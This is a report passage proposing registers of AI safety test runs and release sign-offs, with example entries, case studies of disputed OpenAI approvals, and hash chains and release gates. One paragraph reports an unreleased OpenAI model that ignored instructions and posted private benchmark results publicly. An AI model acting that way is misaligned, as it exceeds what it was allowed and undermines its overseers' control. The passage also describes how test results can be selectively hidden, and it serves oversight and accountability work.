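**Crashed runs** need an entry with the cause of the crash and the number of questions the model had answered. A run that stops after 180 of 200 questions has produced nearly a full result, and a tester who disliked that result might call it a crash. Technical faults can also look like real results. When Batzner and colleagues repeated a published reasoning test on Pythia, a family of open models, they found that the official records contained empty answers, all scored as zero. Their own runs produced text and low scores above zero. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a zero from such a fault would make the model look safer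 than it is.

**Debugging runs** check the test itself, for instance whether the scoring software reads the answers correctly. If staff use a dummy program in place of the model, the run doesn't count as a test run and needs no entry. If they use the real model, they should make a brief entry and mark it as debugging before the run starts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, similarly advises evaluators who refine a test in stages to document what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. Documenting the changes also matters because each one gives evaluators another chance to get a more convenient score.

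**Abandoned tests** stay in the register with the reason for stopping and the results of any runs that took place. An inspector will want to know whether the developer stopped because a contractor was late or because the first three results were bad. If a planned test never starts, staff have to mark the plan's own entry as abandoned, since there is no run to record.

Tests of **earlier versions** belong in the register if the released model was trained from those versions or if the developer considered releasing them. The five failed runs in the example would therefore stay in the register even if the developer later retrained the model. The inspector could then check whether the developer repeated the test on the new version. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), asks developers that tested only an earlier version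 to estimate how that version's abilities differ from the released model's.

**Tests before and after safeguards** need separate entries, because the first show what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards, and the second show how well the safeguards work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrated the difference with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough that the models would answer them. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

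OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the chemistry knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. An inspector who saw only the knowledge scores would think the two models were equally risky. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, but it scored only 45% on the knowledge questions. Without those knowledge scores, the inspector could not tell that o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini if its safeguards failed.

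In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) wrote that companies in early 2025 rarely reported safety tests of a model both with and without its safeguards. They recommended requiring companies to disclose both to approved government bodies. A developer can't assume that the version without safeguards will score highest. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 did better with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests.

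**Outside evaluators' tests** need an entry if the developer commissioned them or gave the evaluator special access. The developer can make the entry when it grants access and add the result later, so that the register still lists the test if an unwelcome result arrives after the release. The developer can't record independent researchers' tests it doesn't know about, but it should make an entry once it receives their results.

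Models used only inside the company need the same entries as released ones. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on GitHub, the public code-sharing site. OpenAI withdrew the model for more testing, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. If OpenAI's register covered only publicly released models, it would omit those tests. State law does little to fill this gap. California already requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, and New York will do so from January 2027, but Transformer notes that neither law specifies what the reports must contain.

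### The fields, with an example entry

An entry needs eight fields. The invented example below shows one of the five failed runs. "Pass" here means a low score, because the test measures dangerous knowledge.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Run 0412; third of five runs in planned group 17 |
| Exact model version | Snapshot of 12 October 2026, with the fingerprint of its files |
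| Purpose and pass mark | To decide whether the model needs stronger biology safeguards. Passes if it answers fewer than 60% of the questions correctly. Fixed on 9 October, before the first run |
| Conditions | 200 virology questions, version 2.1; safeguards off; no web search; one answer per question; temperature 1.0; automatic scoring |
| Result | 131 of 200 correct (65.5%): failed |
| Location of raw output | Read-only archive, folder 0412 |
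| Person responsible | Head of biology testing, by name |
| Status | Complete. Started 13 October 2026 at 09:14, ended at 11:02 |

An entry should identify the tested model by its fingerprint. This is a short code that software calculates from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. A name such as "the October model" is too vague, because the developer may save several snapshots in a month.

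An entry should give the date the developer set the pass mark as well as the mark itself. Without the date, an inspector can't tell whether the developer chose 60% before the run or moved the mark to 70% after seeing 65.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers register their decision criteria before they decide on deployment. Registering them before the first run would be safer, since a developer could otherwise see the results, choose a convenient mark and still meet the deadline. Developers should also fix the scoring method in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examines how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create a finding or reverse it. It describes advance registration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

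Evaluators often leave out the conditions of a test. Every record in Batzner and colleagues' database named the model, but on average across the 31 formats that the data came from, only 27% of records gave the platform that ran it and 23% gave the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The number of tries is just as important, because if the model gets five tries at each question and only the best answer counts, the selection problem arises within a single run.

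The raw output lets an inspector rescore the test or spot faults like Pythia's empty answers. The status field shows whether a run is planned, running, complete, crashed, abandoned or invalid. Staff should never overwrite an entry. In the database that Batzner and colleagues built, records stay unchanged once accepted, and contributors correct or retract them through separate notices.

### How this compares with STREAM and Eval Factsheets

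STREAM has 28 criteria for published model reports, which McCaslin and colleagues drew up with advice from 23 experts. A report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Several criteria match the fields above, including the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the number of runs, and whether the developer set its thresholds in advance.

STREAM goes further than a register entry on what the results mean. It asks the developer to report what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. But it measures only how well a single document reports the tests it includes, so a developer could omit the five failed runs and still score full marks on the rest. One criterion offers some protection by requiring the developer either to give results under other major test conditions or to state that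 it ran no such tests. An inspector with a full register could check that statement.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents a form with 27 questions about the design of a test, such as who created it, what it measures, how it is scored and what its known weaknesses are. One example factsheet covers HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and includes a warning that the problems are public, so a model may have seen them in training. The factsheet doesn't record individual runs of the test or who was responsible for them. A developer could write one factsheet per test and link to it from each entry, so staff wouldn't have to describe the same virology questions hundreds of times.

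### Brief entries and full entries

Recording every run has two drawbacks. A reader looking for five failures may have to search through 1,000 entries, most of them routine. Researchers may also test less freely if every half-formed idea leaves a permanent record under their name. The second problem is more serious, because informal testing often reveals dangers that nobody planned to look for.

One solution is to have software make a brief entry for every run, and to ask staff for a full entry only when a run informs a decision. The brief entry would contain data the software already has: the identifier, the model version, the conditions, the result, the location of the output, the account that started the run, and the status. For a full entry, staff would add the purpose, the pass mark and an explanation of the result. If a full entry takes ten minutes and 120 of the 1,000 runs need one,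 staff would spend 20 hours on full entries, compared with about 167 hours if every run needed one.

Existing work suggests this is practical. The database of Batzner and colleagues requires only a few fields, converts the output of common testing software automatically, and already holds more than 200,000 results. People also need some details more than others. *Evaluation Cards* reports interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, who were asked which items were essential to their work and which were merely helpful. A reader who wants the failures can filter the list by result.

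If staff decide which runs get a full entry after seeing the results, they could write full entries for the passes and leave the failures as single lines among hundreds. So the brief entry must always include the result, and a run should automatically require a full entry if, according to its plan, it will inform a release, if anyone cites it in a report or a sign-off, or if its result crosses a limit in the company's safety policy. The last condition would require a full entry for an alarming result from an informal test, even if nobody wanted to write one.

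Brief entries reduce the work, but researchers may still worry about how an odd result will look later. Labeling exploratory runs as such before they start would help, because these runs have no pass mark and so can't officially pass or fail. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its template separates exploratory analyses from those meant to confirm a finding, and includes disclosure of pilot tests. If an exploratory run produces a worrying result, the developer can set a pass mark and plan a proper test, and both the first result and the follow-up stay in the register.

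## Recording sign-offs, waivers and objections

A sign-off leaves fewer traces than a test run. A test on a computing cluster produces output files and a line in the job log even if nobody writes anything down, but a safety committee can approve a model by nodding in a meeting. Anyone can later claim that the committee approved something it never saw, or more than it did, and without a record a listener can't tell whether the claim is true.

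A test result describes a model, so it shouldn't matter who started the run, but a sign-off is a decision, and its value depends on who made it and when. A sign-off also has a scope, for example a public chat service but not a version that customers can retrain, and it often comes with conditions, such as a stronger filter. Telling a director only that "safety approved the model" leaves out these details.

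### The dispute over GPT-4's features

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had a joint body for these decisions, the Deployment Safety Board. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the companies established the board's processes in 2021. Models that reached certain capability levels needed a review before their first release or a later deployment. The board had already reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

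*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by *The Wall Street Journal*'s Keach Hagey. According to the summary, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors in December 2022, before GPT-4's public release, that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

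Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz covered the same episode in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) relays Farrow's summary. Altman allegedly told the directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved.

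These summaries do not make clear what had happened to the other two enhancements. The joint board might have rejected them, not yet decided on them, or never received them. The word "unapproved" covers both a rejection and a delay, although a rejection would be much more serious.

Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events in the *New Yorker* article, and IBTimes UK notes that some of the most explosive claims remain allegations by former insiders. Toner's criticism goes beyond the GPT-4 features. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that for years Altman withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

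OpenAI has relied on a law firm's review of the board's decision in November 2023 to fire Altman, who returned days later. According to Fortune (2024), the published summary found that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", and the new board unanimously backed Altman. But a finding about why the directors fired him doesn't establish whether the joint board had approved the three enhancements.

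The dispute came up again in the spring of 2026, when a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked Altman under oath whether he was trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." Asked if he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he did not. These answers were about his character in general, so they are weak evidence about what he told the directors in 2022.

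### The test in India

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, citing the *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the test went ahead without the joint board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft first told *The New York Times* that the tests had not used GPT-4, and later confirmed that they had.

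Accounts differ on who was responsible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizing Hagey's reporting in *OpenAI #12*, writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test without the joint board's approval. In Madhyamam's version, Microsoft overrode OpenAI's advice, and OpenAI's leadership did not know at the time. This is a little odd, since someone at OpenAI must have known about the test to advise against it, but the advice may have come from less senior staff.

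A sign-off that doesn't state its scope can easily be read as covering more than was approved. An approval for "GPT-4" could refer to an early version or the final one, with or without the disputed features, and to a small trial or a worldwide launch. Microsoft's statement that the joint board reviewed GPT-4 could therefore be true even if the board never cleared the India test.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the missing exemption

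The best sworn evidence concerns a later model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, gave a video deposition that the court played on 6 May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati testified Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Mowshowitz identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that the company's head lawyer denied having given that advice.

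It is less certain that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released it without one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. But TokenFeed, a weaker source, reports that Murati made sure the model went through the board anyway. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time and one of the directors who removed Altman, testified that he did not know whether it had. In 2023 he had thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but his information was second-hand.

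The jury also heard from David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's side. Schizer said that, assuming Musk's lawyer proved his version of events, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. A register should use the same standard. A good outcome doesn't make up for a missing approval, because the next model may be less safe.

Years later, a court was still relying on executives' memories to establish whether anyone had granted an exemption and whether the joint board had reviewed the model, questions that two dated entries could have settled.

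### What the entry should contain

Whoever makes a decision should record it from their own account. An executive should not be able to enter a lawyer's advice or a committee's approval in their place. If a committee decides, its chair can sign for it and attach the vote.

The invented entry below continues the example of the developer with 1,000 test runs, of which the register holds 940.

| Field | Example entry |
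|---|---|
| Decision | Approved with conditions, 13 November 2026 at 15:20 |
| Signer and role | Chair of the safety committee, by name; the committee voted 4 to 1 |
| Source of authority | Section 3 of the release policy, version of 1 September 2026 |
| Exact version | Snapshot of 9 November 2026, with the fingerprint of its files; safety filter version 4.2 |
| Scope | Public chat service. Excludes retraining by customers and use by partner companies |
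| Evidence | Test report, version 3, and the 940 test entries in the register on 12 November at 17:00 |
| Conditions | Biology filter on for all users before release; repeat of the virology test within 30 days after release |
| Expiry | 13 May 2027, or any change to the model or the filter, whichever comes first |
| Objections | One member wanted the virology test repeated before release. The chair's reply is attached |

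The evidence field needs a fixed copy of what the committee saw, because the register will keep changing. The committee here did not see the five failed runs. If someone adds them to the register in December, an inspector can use the copy to show that they were missing when the committee voted, and ask who kept them out. The copy also protects committee members from later accusations that they ignored results they never had.

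An expiry date stops an old approval from covering a product that has changed. The model's files, and therefore their fingerprint, may stay the same for a year while the developer connects the model to new tools or relaxes a filter, either of which can make it more dangerous. The entry therefore also needs to include the filter's version.

The objections field should never be empty. If nobody objected, the signer should write "none" and list everyone who was given the chance to object. Otherwise an inspector can't tell a unanimous decision from one where the chair asked nobody. Objections should be recorded in the objector's own words, because a signer who summarises them may soften them. Some employees will stay silent if they fear dismissal, so the register should also accept anonymous objections, although these are harder to follow up.

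If OpenAI did advise against the India test, that advice was an objection, and a dated entry would have shown who gave it, who received it and whether Microsoft replied.

### Blank lines for required sign-offs

A developer's own policy determines which sign-offs are required, so the developer can list them all in advance, unlike safety tests, which researchers keep thinking of as they work. When staff start planning a release, the software should therefore create one line for each required sign-off, with the role of the person who must sign and an empty space for the decision. A short program can then find missing sign-offs by looking for blank spaces.

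With such a register, the OpenAI directors in December 2022 would have seen one line for each of the three GPT-4 enhancements. On Hagey's account, one line would have contained an approval, and the other two would have been blank or marked as refused. Toner would not have needed to ask for documents.

Staff should be able to close a line in only four ways: approved (with or without conditions), refused, waived, or not required. Each needs a name and a date. "Not required" needs the most care, because it is an easy way to avoid a review. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, the claim was that the lawyers had said no review was necessary. Only the lawyer who gave that advice should be able to enter it in the register, and the entry should include the rule and the reason. Murati could then have looked for the lawyer's entry instead of relying on Altman's word.

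Somebody has to decide that an event is a release before opening blank lines for it, so a company that regards a trial in one country as an experiment might never open any. The policy should therefore require them whenever people outside the developer get access to a new version, a new feature goes live, or a partner company deploys the model. The developer could also connect the lines to a release gate that blocks the model until staff have closed them all.

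### Four checks on each sign-off

A filled line is not always a valid one. An inspector should make four checks.

First, the sign-off has to predate the release. The register's software should timestamp each entry so that nobody can backdate it. The inspector should compare the timestamp with the first use by anyone outside the developer, which server records can show. The date of the public announcement may be months too late. In GPT-4's case, if the inspector used the public launch date, a review that the joint board finished just before the launch would pass even if people in India had already been using the model.

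Second, the approved version must be the released one. The inspector compares the fingerprint in the entry with that of the model on the company's servers, and does the same for the filters. If either differs, the developer needs a new sign-off or a reason why the old one still applies. Even a small late change matters, because the committee never saw test results for the changed model.

Third, the inspector checks that the policy in force on the day of the decision gave the signer, whether a person or a committee, the power to approve this kind of release. A company lawyer may have authority to interpret the policy but not to judge whether the model is safe. A deputy may have authority only when the chair is away. The inspector should also ask whether the signer had a conflict of interest, such as a bonus that depended on the launch date.

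Finally, the developer must have met each condition. This is easier if every condition has its own line, with an owner, a deadline and a place for evidence. For the example entry, the inspector would look for proof that the biology filter was on at release, and for a virology run in the register within the following 30 days. Conditions due after release are the easiest to forget, because the developer already has the release it wanted.

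If a release needs 12 sign-offs and the register has 11, the set is 92% complete. But if one of the 11 came two days after the release, another refers to an earlier snapshot and a third has a condition that nobody met, only 8 of the required 12 are valid, or 67%. The developer should report both figures and say how it calculated them, because a single "compliance rate" could mean either.

### Waivers, and what banks record

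Sometimes a developer has a good reason to skip a requirement. A security fix may need to go out within hours, or an outside tester may be unavailable. A waiver records that decision. It should have all the fields of a sign-off, plus the requirement it sets aside, the reason, and any temporary protections. It should also expire quickly, or the exception will become normal practice.

Banks have kept lists of their models for years, though by "model" they mean a statistical method for estimating things such as credit losses. The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

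According to SR 26-2, it is common industry practice to keep a comprehensive inventory of models under development or in use. Including models under development lets a reviewer see a model before anybody approves it. The guidance is vague about what to record. An inventory needs "sufficient information to understand model risks", and the level of detail can vary with the model. An AI developer would do better to copy the more specific list in the 2011 guidance, which suggested recording restrictions on a model's use, the people responsible for it, the dates of completed and planned validation, and how long the model should remain valid.

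Validation, the bank's check that a model works as intended, normally comes before first use. SR 26-2 allows an exception for circumstances such as "an urgent business need". The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and decide on controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. An AI developer could require every waiver to record at least these steps. But the guidance does not call for a separate entry for each exception, and says only that documentation can help a bank track them.

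SR 26-2 is also not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so it does not cover a bank's use of Claude or GPT-6 Astra. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators expect to ask the public how banks should manage the risks of such models.

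### Waivers in US federal agencies

US federal agencies have a stricter duty. In memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires them to follow minimum practices for what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls "high-impact AI". JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight among these practices. Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied, so the deadline passed in April 2026.

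An agency can waive a practice, but it must track the waiver, report it to OMB and disclose it publicly. The law firm Hunton adds that the agency must publish a justification and stop or pause any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum requirements. Agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year, along with their decisions about risk.

The waivers are more useful when read with the list of AI uses. Alone, they show only the exceptions an agency admitted to. With the list, an outsider can take each high-impact system and ask for either proof of compliance or a waiver. A system with neither is a likely violation. She can also question an agency's decision that a system is not high-impact, which could otherwise let the agency avoid the rules unnoticed. She would still miss a system that the agency left off the list.

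The memorandum governs the government's own use of AI and does not require companies like OpenAI or Anthropic to do the same. They could do so voluntarily by publishing a list of released models and a list of the waivers for each. A company may reasonably want to delay publishing a waiver that would reveal a weak safeguard to attackers, but it could still publish the number of waivers and give the details to a regulator.

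### Clinical safety sign-off in the NHS

In England's National Health Service, both the manufacturer of a software product and the hospital or other organisation that uses it sign for the software, the manufacturer under the standard DCB0129 and the user under DCB0160. Each must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. Each also keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and the measures against them, and writes a safety case report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

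The standards are stricter about who can sign than most AI companies' policies are. The officer who approves the safety case must hold a clinical registration, so a sales director can't approve it, however senior. A clinician who approves something reckless could also have to answer to a professional regulator, and no comparable body licenses people to approve AI models. But the officer works for the company or hospital whose product or project is under review, so the system depends on their willingness to disappoint their employer.

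To measure compliance, an inspector can start from a hospital's list of software in use, rather than from the reports, and ask for both safety case reports for each product. The compliance rate is the share of products that have both reports covering the version in use.

The two signatures cover different risks because the manufacturer knows how the software works, while the hospital knows its patients, staff and other systems. AI developers and their partners could divide sign-offs in the same way. For the test in India, OpenAI would have signed for the version of GPT-4 it supplied, and Microsoft for its use in Bing. If Microsoft had gone ahead against OpenAI's advice, the register would have shown Microsoft's signature, a blank line where OpenAI's would have gone, and OpenAI's dated objection.

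## Getting every test into the register when it is run

A developer can list the required sign-offs in advance, but not every test run. It can instead have software create each test's entry when the run starts, or earlier, so that the register doesn't depend on staff remembering to add it.

### One run from plan to release

Run 0412, the failed virology test in the invented example, is missing from the register. The table shows how software could have entered it in stages, starting four days before anyone saw a score.

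| When | What happens | What the software adds to the register |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October | A tester files the plan for group 17, with five runs and a pass mark of 60% | The plan, and five blank lines numbered 0410 to 0414 |
| 13 October, 09:14 | She starts the third run | The status "running" on line 0412, with the fingerprint of the model's files |
| 13 October, 11:02 | The run ends | The result, the status "complete" and the location of the raw log |
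| Before the release | Staff ask to release a model trained from this snapshot | The release gate's answer, with a list of anything missing |

An informal test has no plan, so it gets the next free number when it starts. Abandoned runs keep their numbers, so an inspector who finds 0411 and 0413 but no 0412 knows that somebody removed an entry or failed to make one.

This only works if a run can't start without a number. Otherwise ACCA's objection to unbroken invoice numbers applies here too. The developer can enforce the rule by having the server that holds the unreleased model answer only requests that carry a valid run number, so a tester who skips the register would get no answers to score.

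The rule suits an early snapshot that only a few testers use. It is harder to apply once hundreds of employees use the model for ordinary work, because they need access without a run number and could use that access to run unregistered tests.

### What Inspect logs automatically

Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), already does much of the recording. It automatically writes a log file for every test it runs, as UK AISI's *Log Files* explains. The file contains the names of the test and the model, the time, the settings, and each question with the model's answer and score.

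Inspect also writes a log if the test crashes or the tester interrupts it, so a tester who stops a run because she dislikes the early scores still leaves a record. If she retries the test, Inspect creates a second log and keeps the first. Both logs have the same task identifier, and the second may reuse answers from the first. The register should link the two so that an inspector doesn't count the same answers twice.

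Scores sometimes need correcting, for instance because of a bug in the grading software. Inspect's function for editing scores keeps the original score and stores an author and a reason for the change. But the person making the change can enter any name as the author, and another function can overwrite the old log file with a changed one. The edit history is therefore useful for tracking honest corrections but does little to stop someone from falsifying a score.

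Inspect has other gaps as a source for a register:

- By default it saves logs in a folder on the machine where the tester is working, which could be her own laptop.
- It names each file with the time, the test and a unique code, so deleting a file leaves no gap in a sequence.
- It records the model's name, so the developer should add the fingerprint to the log, along with the run number and the pass mark.

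The developer can send all logs to shared storage by changing one setting, but a tester can override that setting with a command. So the register's software should leave a run open until its log is in an archive where nobody can overwrite or delete files.

Testing software also has bugs. UK AISI's release notes for Inspect include a fix for agent commands that could bypass transcript recording, and another for a function that missed some questions when reading a log. A developer should note the version of the testing software in each entry so that it can find the affected runs when such a bug is discovered.

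### Detecting deleted entries with a hash chain

Once an entry exists, the next danger is that someone deletes or alters it. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short code, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find other data with the same code. In a chain, software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

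Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the i-th entry and h_i is its code. Each code therefore depends on all the earlier entries.

In a toy version simple enough to check by hand, each entry is the number of correct answers. The chain starts from a code of 1. For each entry, H multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the new number and takes the remainder after dividing by 997.

| Run | Correct answers | Code in the original chain | Code after someone deletes run 0412 |
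|---|---|---|---|
| 0411 | 112 | 31 × 1 + 112 = 143 | 143 |
| 0412 | 131 | 31 × 143 + 131 = 4,564, remainder 576 | (deleted) |
| 0413 | 118 | 31 × 576 + 118 = 17,974, remainder 28 | 31 × 143 + 118 = 4,551, remainder 563 |

The original chain ends in 28 and the shortened one in 563. If someone kept run 0412 but changed its 131 to a passing 119, the chain would end in 653. With a function this simple, someone could easily alter the records and still get the same final code, so a real register would use a standard function such as SHA-256, whose codes are 256 bits long.

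The comparison needs a copy of the original code that the developer cannot change. Otherwise, whoever deletes the entry can recalculate all the later codes and present 563 as the correct one. The developer could send the latest code to its auditor or regulator every hour. This creates no security problem, because the code reveals nothing useful about the tests. The auditor would still miss an entry added and deleted within the same hour, or any deletion it never checked for.

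A hash chain cannot reveal a test that nobody entered in the register. If the tester had never entered run 0412, the chain would have ended in 563 from the start and passed every check. A developer that advertises a "tamper-proof" register has therefore shown only that it did not change the entries it chose to make.

### Release gates

A release gate can detect some tests that never reached the register, because it compares the entries with a list of what should be there. Before it lets a model version go live, it should check that:

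- each test the policy requires has a completed run on this version, or a waiver
- every run number issued for this version has a final status
- the sign-offs cover this version, and their evidence includes all its failed runs

A release can go ahead after a failed test, but the gate ensures that the people who sign off on it have the result when they sign. Staff will occasionally need to override the gate, and when they do, the software should create a waiver that names them.

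OpenAI's procedures come close to this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company first trains and tests a model in sandboxes, then lets employees use it, and finally offers it to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. Unwelcome results can stop a release, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. But the reviewers can weigh only the results they receive. A technical gate would also check automatically for required tests that nobody had submitted.

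Somebody also has to test the release gate. An auditor could submit a dummy model with one required entry missing and check whether the gate stops it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) include release gates and override controls among the things a company's own auditors could examine. They expect such audits to cost less and delay releases less than audits of the models.

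### The Boeing door plug

Boeing had a gate of this kind, and it failed because it checked only existing entries. On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed through about 14,830 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the plane left the factory without the four bolts that stop the plug from sliding upwards.

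Boeing kept its official production records in a system called CMES. Staff used another system, the Shipside Action Tracker, to ask for help and follow up on delays, but its entries did not count as production records.

On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets next to the plug and recorded them in CMES. They also opened a request in the tracker, because a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, was responsible for the repair. The repair crew had to open the plug to reach the rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record in CMES first, and a tracker entry on 17 September included a reminder: "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." According to another entry, a mechanic was opening the "door" the next morning, but nobody created the removal record.

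Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September. A photograph that workers sent each other shows no bolts in the three visible bolt positions.

The removal record would have listed the steps for refitting the bolts and called for a quality inspection. It would also have been an open item on the rivet job, and CMES blocked a job's final sign-off until staff had cleared all open items. Without the record, CMES did not block the sign-off, and an inspector gave it on 20 September after checking that the recorded steps had signatures. She did not look at the plane, and by then wall panels covered the plug.

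CMES also contained a false entry about the same repair. On 6 September, a Spirit contractor recorded that he had replaced the rivets. Boeing's inspectors looked at the rivets the same day and found that someone had only painted over them. They caught the false entry within hours because it showed which work to check. Nobody noticed the missing entry for more than three months, until the accident.

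The investigators never established who opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days, and none of the workers who gave statements said they knew. A later search of CMES found 62 cases since 2018 in which staff had opened or removed such a plug, all with the proper removal records. The search can't show that staff recorded every opening, because it could only find the recorded ones.

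The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. The instructions on removals were more than 50 pages long and covered exceptions at greater length than when a record was necessary. The only door-team member with experience of opening these plugs was on leave. A better link between the two systems could have helped, though it would not have solved everything. If the tracker request had automatically created a blank removal line in CMES, someone would have had to complete it or mark it "not needed" before the final sign-off.

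Researchers at an AI developer may arrange a safety test in a chat channel, discuss the bad result there and never enter the test in the register. The developer could require every request for a safety test to go through a form that issues a run number, and have software flag chat messages that mention a test without a run number.

After the accident, Boeing changed CMES so that only people with extra training can start a removal record. This may improve the records, but an untrained worker who opens a part can no longer start one. An AI register should instead let anyone start an entry and limit who can close it.

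Boeing and Spirit also designed retention devices for the plug that stop workers from fitting the wall panels until the devices are engaged, a check that does not depend on records. Similarly, a release gate should calculate the fingerprint of the model's files itself instead of using the version that staff typed in.

### Certificate Transparency, and who could refuse a model

The company that wants to release the product controls the gates described so far. Certificate Transparency, a system for website security, gives that control to another party.

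When you visit your bank's website, your browser checks a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google's sites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google could not easily have known, because there was no public list of the certificates that authorities had issued in its name.

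Google engineers then designed public logs for certificates. An authority submits each certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed receipt promising to publish the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates without such receipts since 2018, and Firefox since 2025. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but it would be useless for attacking people who use these browsers. If the authority logs a false certificate, the browser will accept it, but the owner of the website can find it in the log and have it revoked.

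The logs use a branching version of the hash chain called a Merkle tree. It can prove that an entry is in a log of about 1,000 using only 10 codes, without revealing the other entries. An AI developer could use the same method to prove to a customer that a required biology test is in its register while keeping the details secret. The customer and the regulator should also compare the codes they receive, in case the developer keeps a different register for each of them.

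Several organisations could play the browser's part for AI by refusing to run, sell or buy a model without receipts for its required tests and sign-offs:

| Who refuses | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | They can check every release automatically | The developer can switch the check off |
| Cloud companies that sell access to other firms' models | They control an important sales channel | Some have invested in the developers or compete with them, and developers also sell directly |
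| Sites that host downloadable models | They can check a model before publishing it | They can't stop people from using copies obtained elsewhere |
| Government agencies and other large customers | They don't profit from the release | They can refuse only for themselves |
| A regulator | It can cover every sales channel | It needs a law, and staff to enforce it |

Medical journals showed that refusing unregistered work can be effective without a law when they stopped publishing unregistered trials. Cloud companies could likewise refuse to offer AI models with unregistered tests. They are the closest match to the journals because a few of them reach many customers, and they could automate the check. But only a regulator could impose the rule on all developers who sell their models directly.

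All of this works better for required tests than for optional ones. A browser checks only the certificate it is given, so it can't detect that others are missing from the public logs, such as those a company issues for its internal network. Similarly, a cloud company could ask for receipts for 30 safety tests on a published list, but it would have no reason to ask about a 31st that a researcher invented last week.

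Even when a test is required, a developer could repeat it until the model passes and register only the pass, and every receipt would still be in order. To prevent this, the developer's model server would have to reject test requests that have no run number, and someone outside the testing team would have to verify that it does, for instance by comparing job logs with the register.

### Tests run by AI agents

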